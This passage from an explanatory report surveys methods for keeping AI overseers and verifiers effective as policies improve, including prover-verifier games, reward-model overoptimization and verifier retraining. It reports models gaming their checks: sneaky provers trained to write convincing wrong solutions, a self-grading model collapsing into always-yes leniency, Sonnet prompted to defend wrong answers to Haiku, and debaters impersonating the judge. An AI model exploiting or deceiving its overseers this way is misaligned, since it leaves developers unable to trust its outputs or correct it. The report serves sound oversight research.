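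An honest prover with a suitable argument wins against any estimator, so it loses nothing by committing first. The estimator has to commit second because the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues constructs it by repeatedly playing the prover against itself, which requires a fixed prover. The resulting estimator needs little more computation than the prover.

This does not contradict Anil and colleagues' result, because the estimator is the prover's opponent, not the judge. The judge still goes first in the sense that the protocol fixes the rule for deciding the winner, including when to consult human judgement, before either player commits.

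The guarantee for honest provers covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions hold when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too sensitive to such changes. A July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.

### Training language models in rounds

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the verifier-first game to language models to make their solutions legible, meaning easy for a person or weaker model to check. They had found that training a model only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems made its solutions harder to follow. The model began solving each problem in several ways, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible, although its answers were still right.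 People became slower and less accurate at checking its work.

All the models came from the GPT-4 family. The researchers split the problems, all with known answers, into one half for training the verifier and another for training the prover. Each round then had two stages:

1. Train a verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. In the first round, the solutions come from the initial prover. Later rounds add solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
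2. Freeze the verifier and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning. A prompt tells the prover to be either "helpful", which means writing correct and convincing solutions, or "sneaky", which means writing incorrect but convincing ones.

Both models restarted from their initial weights each round, so only the verifier's training data changed. Those data prepare the verifier for the prover's response. A fixed judge without such preparation also commits first, but possibly to a poor rule, as most of the judges in Wang's experiments did.

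The prover's reward depended on the margin by which a solution's verifier score beat the average for the same problem and role. A helpful prover earned the margin if the solution was correct and lost it if the solution was wrong. The reverse applied to a sneaky prover. Any solution that scored no better than average earned −1. A helpful prover therefore earned less for a correct solution with a below-average score than for a wrong one that beat the average by 0.5, which earned −0.5. This departs from the theory, in which a solution that fits its role always earns more than one that doesn't.

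Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave the prover the verifier's score if the solution fitted its role and a fixed penalty otherwise. Training went worse, and the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier did not rise consistently. The two roles had developed such different styles that a tiny network could tell them apart. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors, much as Anil and colleagues' verifiers might have learned a prover's habits.

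With the main reward, the sneaky prover needed more steps in each round to write wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones. Its errors also became subtler. In an early round, it answered a question about selling lemonade by speculating about the seller's relatives. In a later one, it calculated the cost of painting 1,150 square feet with paint that covers 400 square feet per gallon. It wrote 3.25 gallons instead of 2.875, so the otherwise tidy solution used the cost of four gallons instead of three.

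### The checks by people

In the main human study, 75 paid judges made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. Their accuracy and speed on the helpful prover's solutions improved over the rounds. By the end, the prover solved substantially more problems than the initial model, and its solutions were just as easy to check.

The paper also reports that people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors. This result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the solutions in order of training round over about a month. Practice or fatigue could have affected the results, and Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot as potentially flawed. There is therefore better evidence that models' correct solutions became easier for people to check than that errors which fool a small model also fool people.

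### How large the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's pretraining compute relative to the prover's.

| Verifier's compute relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, and weak provers whose solutions were hard to read |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | Helpful provers improved, and sneaky provers took longer to succeed |
| Equal | Strong provers with hard-to-read solutions, and no gain in the verifier's robustness |

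They suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check at all. When the two models are very similar, the sneaky prover may be able to predict the verifier's mistakes more easily. This would be another drawback of starting an overseer as a copy of the policy.

But they could not rule out poorly chosen settings. The main setting they tuned was the mix of solutions from earlier rounds, and they tuned it only for a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute. The same mix may not have suited the extreme sizes.

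Within the range that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. The researchers trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards to attack each verifier. After the first round, none of them fooled a verifier with 1/100 of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Two of the three could still fool a verifier with 1/1,000 of the prover's compute until about the fifth round.

In a simpler version of the training, the prover was not assigned a role and was rewarded only according to the verifier's score. Medium-sized verifiers, with about 1/300 to 1/100 of the prover's compute, improved most over the rounds, but an equal-sized verifier also improved somewhat. The failure at equal size may therefore depend on the type of training. In the same pilot study, the simpler version did not make solutions significantly easier for people to judge.

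These ratios are encouraging for anyone who needs a small overseer, but they come from one set of easy problems with fairly standard solutions. A verifier with 1/1,000 of the compute may check an arithmetic problem about paint well but a research proof very badly. A developer should measure how well the verifier performs the actual check before relying on any such ratio.

### Known answers and the cost in accuracy

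Both stages of the method rely on ground truth, because the verifier's training and the prover's reward both depend on which solutions are correct. In the experiments, the developer could have gotten more correct answers by training the prover on the answer key alone. The extra training is useful mainly if the verifier's skill and the prover's clear style carry over to problems without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that training on varied tasks would achieve this, but they did not test it.

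The task must also allow a written justification that a weaker model can check. People can recognise a face without being able to explain how, and a prover could likewise be unable to explain its answer. Even where explanations are possible, the labels cover only the final answer, so training treats faulty reasoning as correct when it reaches the right answer.

Legibility also reduced accuracy. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracy of Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover at about 60%, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correct answers. They tried to avoid this loss by using two models, a solver and a translator. The solver trains first, only for correct answers. The translator then rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it, and is rewarded only for keeping the solver's answer.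 If that answer is wrong, the translator loses reward for making it convincing. A separate, sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. Kim and Lee's proof covers a game where the verifier commits first, but in each round of their experiment the translators train before the verifier does.

| Model | Accuracy on grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
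| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. But the ordinary prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, and Kim and Lee acknowledge that this may explain part of its low score. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, and observed only that the text generally became shorter and better organised.

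Separating the two jobs leaves the solver free to reason in whatever way works best, but the translation may not describe how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable for an overseer that only checks correctness, but a monitor looking for bad intentions would still need to examine the solver's own reasoning.

### Evidence from harder questions

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested 12 open models for the same conflict between accuracy and legibility. Small models were given part of a strong model's reasoning on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions, and the study measured how often they could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, but the correlation was only −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness,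 while Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the three most accurate, ranked first. High accuracy does not always make reasoning hard for weaker models to use. Weak monitors also found more helpful reasoning easier to verify in mathematics and logic, but this was less clear on questions that depended on facts.

A verifier can also become too strict. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) trained one role to search for evidence and another to answer questions from it. The answering role could refuse if the evidence was insufficient, and the searching role earned a reward only if the evidence was sufficient and the answering role accepted it. Refusing correctly was easier to learn than answering correctly, so the answering role was at risk of refusing too often. Park and colleagues countered this by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient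 evidence, which gave the answering role practice on difficult but answerable cases. A developer who trains a verifier mostly on clever wrong answers could similarly include correct answers that look unconvincing.

Some verifiers resist deception without any special training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend wrong answers to hard science questions before the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not know about the deception. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs. The rate rose to 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence. However, Sonnet was only prompted to deceive, and a prover trained against Haiku's verdicts might succeed much more often.

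## Updating the overseer as the policy improves

An overseer that passes every test before training starts can still become outdated, because the policy and its mistakes change during training. The developer then has to decide when to update the overseer and where to get labels for the policy's new outputs.

### What happens when the overseer stays fixed

If a policy trains for long enough against a fixed overseer, its scores can keep rising while its outputs get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect with models from the GPT-3 family. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then trained a policy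 against one of the smaller models and used the large model's score as the true, or "gold", measure of the quality of its answers. The gold score rose at first and later fell.

The result depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The usual measure of this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the trained policy and the original give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy favours answers that the original would rarely write. If d is the square root of the divergence, then under reinforcement learning

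gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α reflects how much the policy gains from the overseer's good judgements, and β how quickly the overseer's errors reduce that gain. Larger reward models had a smaller β. With made-up values of 0.3 for α and 0.1 for β, the gold score peaks at 0.74 when d is about 7, and the gain is gone by a d of about 20.

A common safeguard, the KL penalty, reduces the reward as the policy moves further from the original. In these experiments it worked like stopping training early. The gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty kept the policy closer to the answers the overseer could judge but did not make the overseer harder to exploit.

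Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise faster than one with 1.2 billion. The two peaked at almost the same divergence. This would be good news for weak overseers if it held generally, but the study compared only two sizes of policy, and neither could deliberately manipulate a reward model. Zhou and colleagues later found that a verifier accepted far more wrong answers from a stronger generator, which suggests that today's models may behave differently.

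Retraining the reward model on fresh labels should help. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds

β × d × ln k

to the gold score. In the made-up example, a policy that moves a distance of 20 in one round ends up where it started, while one that covers it in four rounds gains about 2.8. This is a calculation and not an experiment. It assumes that distances add up across rounds and that each new reward model suits its policy as well as the first one did. The second assumption is doubtful if the policy's errors become harder to spot.

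More labels at the start are a poor substitute for later ones. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of the KL divergence and ln(number of labelled comparisons))

Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so the achievable gain rises by only about 41%. The formula fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It also suggests that once the divergence exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further through training adds risk without adding gain.

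All of these comparisons came from the starting policy's answers. The theory also assumes that the developer picks the pairs to label before learning which answers are good. A developer who labels some pairs early and the rest after the policy has changed isn't limited by that assumption, which is a reason to spread labeling across the run.

### Freezing a verifier during reasoning training

More recent experiments use verifiers that write out their reasoning, and several include a version in which the verifier stays fixed. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on problems without known answers. The model answers each problem many times, and the most common answer serves as the label. In the paper's method, the same model also acts as a verifier, checking the candidate answers when the vote is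 too divided to trust.

When the verifier was frozen, its error rate rose above 35% as the policy improved. Compared with letting the verifier keep learning, freezing it lowered the policy's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 18.2% to 9.8% and its chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts from 47.0% to 28.8%. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but freezing the verifier also reduced performance on the other four benchmarks in the comparison.

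In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the policy solved 69.0% when the verifier learned alongside it and 64.6% when the verifier was frozen. Training on majority votes with no verifier gave 65.1%, so the frozen verifier did not help.

A frozen verifier can even hurt training. In *RL Tango* (2025), a policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned to join the last letters of a list of words. It earned rewards for correct answers and for each reasoning step that a verifier approved. With a frozen verifier, the policy made no progress for 20 training steps and finished below one trained on the answer key alone.

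These comparisons probably overstate the harm from freezing a trained overseer, because the frozen verifiers had apparently had little or no training in judging, and some of the harm came from that. The rising error rate that Li and colleagues recorded is better evidence of a verifier becoming outdated, since a lack of training alone would make it inaccurate from the start but not steadily worse.

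### How DeepSeekMath-V2 updates its verifier

Shao and colleagues updated a verifier over several rounds to grade mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which can't be checked against an answer key. They collected 17,503 competition problems and had a language model write proofs and revise them repeatedly. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one.

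The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's problems and then score it. As long as it used the required format, its reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward doesn't penalize a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof 0 but cites an error that isn't there. The experts therefore also scored a set of the verifier's written analyses. The researchers used those scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the cited errors were real and justified the verdict. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so inventing an error lowered the reward even when the verdict was right.

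The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its verdicts remained as accurate as before. However, both averages came from the meta-verifier, whose scores the verifier had trained on, so the real improvement may be smaller.

In every round, the verifier trained first and the policy that writes proofs started from its weights, despite the risk of shared errors. From the second round on, the verifier started from a checkpoint that combined both skills. Before the policy had any training in self-assessment, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Its reward therefore included an honest assessment:

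reward = 0.76 × proof's score + 0.24 × quality of the policy's own assessment

A policy that writes a hopeless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it accurately describes the proof's faults and 0 if it calls the proof perfect. A complete proof with an accurate assessment gets the full reward of 1.

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. At first the researchers helped the experts by giving them several of the verifier's analyses for each proof. They then automated the labelling:

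1. The verifier analyses the proof n times.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports a problem m times. The analysis stands if most of the checks support it.
3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem stands, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling completely. According to Shao and colleagues, quality checks showed good agreement with expert judgements.

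### What repeated checks can and cannot find

The procedure relies on repeated checks catching errors that a single check misses. Suppose one pass finds a given flaw 30% of the time. If the passes are independent, the chance that at least one of eight finds it is

1 − 0.7⁸ = 94%

But the passes come from the same model, so they may tend to miss the same flaws. The next table keeps the average rate at 30% per pass but varies how the rate is distributed across flaws. The correlation is between the results of two passes on the same proof.

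| Chance of finding a flaw in one pass | Correlation | Found in 8 passes | Found in 64 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every flaw | 0 | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 50% for half of the flaws, 10% for the rest | 0.19 | 78% | 99.9% |
| 60% for half of the flaws, 0% for the rest | 0.43 | 50% | 50% |
| 100% for 30% of the flaws, 0% for the rest | 1 | 30% | 30% |

More passes can find flaws the model sometimes misses, but not flaws it always misses. A developer can't distinguish the two using the 30% figure alone. They need to run many passes over each of a set of proofs with known flaws and check whether the share of flaws found keeps rising or levels off.

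Repeated checks also multiply false alarms, which is why the meta-verifier matters. If each pass over a sound proof has a 10% chance of producing a false complaint, eight passes will produce at least one for 57% of sound proofs. Suppose that the meta-verifier upholds 10% of false complaints and 90% of real ones, that two upheld complaints are enough to label a proof as flawed, and that all complaints about a proof give it the same score. Eight passes then give these labels:

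| Proof | Labelled flawed | Discarded or sent to an expert | Labelled perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.3% | 7% | 92% |
| Flawed, every flaw equally easy to find | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Flawed, half of the flaws invisible to the verifier | 49% | 1% | 50% |

Flaws that the checking passes miss do the most damage, because the procedure labels the proofs containing them as perfect and the next verifier learns to give such proofs a score of 1. Hardly any of these proofs reach an expert, since experts see only proofs with at least one upheld complaint. To find such flaws, a developer would have to send experts a random sample of the proofs labelled perfect, or add passes by a model that misses different kinds of flaws.

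Expert grades for the final policy's proofs provide a check on the whole process. The policy fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Each complete solution had passed all 64 of the verifier's checks. When the policy did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real gaps in its proof. Invisible flaws therefore can't have been common on problems of this kind, although a research proof may contain errors unlike any in the original expert labels.

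### Where other methods get their labels

Updating an overseer helps only if the new labels contain information that the overseer lacks. In DeepSeekMath-V2, this information came from experts in the early rounds and later from extra computation guided by what those experts had taught the two verifiers. Other methods get it from answer keys, stored labels or agreement between answers.

*RL Tango* is the most direct source. In its main experiments, the policy was a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, and the verifier was a general model of the same size that was worse at mathematics. The verifier earned a reward when its final verdict on whether a solution was right agreed with an answer key. After a warm-up, the verifier was updated once for every three policy updates.

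The verifier is useful for judging individual steps, which had no labels. Its final verdict is redundant when an answer key is available. The policy's reward combined the answer key with the step verdicts, whose weight fell from 10% to 0.1% during training to limit reward hacking. After 200 steps of training, the policy averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a policy trained on the answer key alone. The verifier also became better at finding the first wrong step in a solution, although it had trained only on whole solutions.

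*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report for a language model with about a trillion parameters, describes how the model acts as its own critic on tasks with no answer key, such as creative writing. The model compares its answers in pairs against written criteria. It first learned to judge from preference data. During reinforcement learning, the critic keeps updating on the policy's latest answers to tasks that a program or an answer key can check. The critic applies what it learns from this independent signal to the tasks with no answer key.

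This keeps the critic familiar with the policy's current style and reasoning, but it assumes that better judgement in mathematics or programming carries over to essays. Some exploits would not show up in the new labels. If the policy learned to flatter the reader, for example, training on checkable tasks would do little to teach the critic to penalise it, because flattery does not change whether a program passes its tests. Some of the written criteria target reward hacking, but people have to anticipate a trick before they can write a rule against it.

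Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft-SVeRL* what can go wrong when a policy grades itself without outside labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a word limit and a list of forbidden words. The model wrote an answer, then judged whether it met each requirement, and its reward depended on the share it judged as met. A model that shares weights with its judge can raise this reward by writing better answers or by judging more leniently.

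The model took the second route. After 400 steps, its score on IFEval, a test that a program grades, had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. When a fixed copy of the original model did the judging instead, the policy finished at 73.8%, so the drop came from letting the reward change the judge.

They added three safeguards:

- **Stored labels:** the model also trains as a judge on examples with known verdicts. This is the only independent signal of the three.
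- **Replay:** it trains on judgements of its own recent answers when its votes clearly favour yes or no. This covers the policy's current mistakes, but the labels are the model's own.
- **A penalty for leniency:** when an answer fails the checklist as a whole, the model loses reward for the yes votes on its requirements.

With all three safeguards and eight votes per requirement, the score reached 77.0% after 100 steps. A stronger penalty gave worse results than a mild one, probably because it also discouraged correct yes votes. Separate judges with 20 and 120 billion parameters brought the policy to 82.4% and 84.0%, although those runs lasted twice as long. The safeguards stopped the collapse but did not make the model as useful a judge as a stronger, separate model.

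*CoVerRL* uses no outside labels. Its only signal is agreement among 32 answers to each problem, measured by majority vote. This signal deteriorates during training. When a model trained on majority votes alone, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70%.

Suppose that all 32 of a policy's answers to a problem are wrong, and that training rewards the most common answer. If only eight answers agree, the other 24 correctly get no reward. If training makes the policy more consistent until 28 agree, 28 wrong answers get a reward. Pan and colleagues call this the consensus trap. Discarding problems with a weak majority does not solve it, because the dangerous errors are the ones the policy makes consistently.

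To address this, they have the same model check up to eight of the solutions behind the majority answer, and they drop the problem unless most of those solutions pass. The model learns to check solutions by treating the majority answer as correct and the rarest answer as wrong. It can learn from these labels because they are right more often than not, and because checking the reasoning can reveal errors that counting answers can't. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging its own solutions to MATH500 problems rose from 54.0% to 86.5%.

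In a smaller model, the share of wrong solutions that the verifier caught rose from 22% to nearly 50%, while it rejected about 5% of correct solutions throughout. If 70 of 100 majority answers are correct, filtering at the initial rates leaves labels that are 74% correct, compared with 82% at the later rates. But about half of the wrong solutions still pass, and both roles train on them.

Agreement can still replace much of an answer key when the model is already fairly good. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model started with an average accuracy of 31.3% on six benchmarks. Training raised this to 42.5% without an answer key and 45.6% with one, so agreement and self-checking achieved 78% of the gain from training with the key. The method uses the majority answer when at least 60% of the answers agree and the verifier's choice when fewer than 40% do. It also penalises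 the verifier more for passing a wrong answer than for rejecting a right one. Five of the six benchmarks have definite answers that many attempts can agree on, as in training, and the sixth is multiple choice. Research plans have no comparable answers, so there is no agreement of this kind to count.

### Signs that the policy has outrun the overseer

The developer can't tell from the overseer's scores whether it has become outdated, because the scores rise both when the policy improves and when it exploits the overseer. The developer needs other measurements, but a worrying result on any of them can also have a harmless cause.

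| Sign | What it takes to measure | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer's scores rise while accuracy on checkable tasks stays flat | Tasks with known answers that neither model trains on | The policy is improving only on other tasks |
| The false acceptance rate rises on fresh outputs | Reliable labels for a random sample of those outputs | The policy has stopped making easy mistakes |
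| The overseer passes, or rejects, nearly everything | Only its verdicts | The tasks are too easy or too hard |
| The policy's answers become very similar | Only the answers | The policy has found a good method |

When the second sign appears, the overseer needs an update whether or not the policy has learned to hide its remaining mistakes, because the overseer can't catch them.

A developer who checks only the answers that the overseer passes can also mistake a better policy for better oversight. In the earlier example, the policy got 40 of 100 answers right, and a third of the answers that the overseer passed were wrong. Suppose the policy later gets 80 right, and the overseer still passes 90% of right answers but now passes 60% of wrong ones instead of 30%. Only 14% of the answers it passes are then wrong, even though its false acceptance rate has doubled.

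To estimate the false acceptance rate, the developer has to label rejected answers too. This takes more labels as the policy improves, because wrong answers become rarer. Estimating the rate to within about 10 percentage points takes about 100 wrong answers. Finding that many takes about 500 labels when the policy is 80% accurate and about 2,000 when it is 95% accurate.

Retesting the overseer on outputs from the start of the run takes less work than testing it on new ones, but the results can be misleading because it may still judge the old outputs well while failing on new ones. The old outputs are still useful after an update, because if the overseer gets worse on them, it has probably forgotten how to catch earlier mistakes.

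A sudden change in the pass rate can reveal, without any labels, that a verifier has collapsed into accepting or rejecting everything. Early in *RL Tango*'s training, most of the policy's solutions were incorrect, so a verifier could earn a high reward by always answering "incorrect". To counter this, *RL Tango* weighted each correct solution in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of correct solutions, and did the same for incorrect ones. With 10 correct and 90 incorrect solutions, each correct one counts three times as much as each incorrect one.

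Pan and colleagues saw the same collapse when they combined majority voting with an existing training method. The verifier stopped accepting right answers, and the policy's accuracy after revision fell from about 45% to nearly zero. Part of the fix was to train on equal numbers of supposedly right and supposedly wrong solutions. A developer can quickly confirm a collapse by testing the verifier on a small set of answers known to be right or wrong, because a collapsed verifier will accept or reject them all.

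Uniform answers may be the earliest warning sign. In experiments by Li and colleagues, the solution lengths of policies trained with an answer key kept a standard deviation of 800 to 1,500 tokens. When majority votes supplied the labels instead, the standard deviation fell to 400 to 650 tokens before the policy began to solve fewer problems over repeated attempts. This evidence comes from one kind of training in mathematics, so in other settings a similar drop is better treated as a reason to label a sample than as proof that something has gone wrong.

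### Pausing, relabelling and rolling back

Once there is good evidence that the overseer has fallen behind, the first step is to stop training the policy on the overseer's verdicts, because the policy learns more about the overseer's errors with every update. Training can continue on tasks with ground truth. The same precaution can be applied to individual problems. The method of Li and colleagues skips the update when no candidate answer passes the verifier, and Shao and colleagues discarded proofs that the automated procedure could not settle.

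The next step is to label fresh outputs. Random samples are best for measuring the overseer's error rates, but training benefits more from cases the overseer is likely to get wrong, such as accepted answers where repeated checks disagree. Some labels should also go to answers the overseer accepts with confidence, since repeated checks won't disagree about an error it misses every time.

Updating the overseer on a very small batch of new labels may achieve little. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times did not. An overseer that already works should need fewer new labels than one starting from scratch, but the result suggests that repeating labels is a poor substitute for collecting more. The training set should also include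 data from earlier rounds, so that the overseer still recognizes old tricks.

A long pause in the policy's training has diminishing returns for the overseer. When *RL Tango* froze the policy and trained only the verifier, the verifier improved at first, then levelled off once it had learned what it could from that policy's outputs. Policy training can resume when the overseer passes its test on labelled answers it did not train on.

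Updating the overseer may not be enough if the policy has already learned an exploit. Suppose the policy puts a misleading phrase in every answer and the updated overseer rejects them all. Every answer gets a reward of 0, so under GRPO all the advantages are zero, and the reward provides no gradient for dropping the phrase. This could easily have happened in the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where almost every solution eventually contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent.

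In such a case, the developer should keep the updated overseer and return the policy to the last checkpoint whose own outputs had an acceptable false acceptance rate. The checkpoint with the highest reward would be a bad choice, because the exploit may be what earned the reward. Kirchner and colleagues went further and restarted the prover from its initial weights in every round, which removes any learned exploit but also discards the useful training.

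Rolling back discards the training done since that checkpoint, so testing often saves compute as well as reducing risk. If a developer tests the overseer every 50 steps, a failed test means losing at most about 50 steps of training, as long as the first test after a problem appears detects it.

Updating the overseer requires someone or something that can label the new outputs correctly. If experts can no longer tell the policy's good answers from its bad ones, pausing training to collect their labels won't help. They may judge better with critiques or a debate. If that fails too, training under their oversight can go no further than the last checkpoint they could judge reliably.
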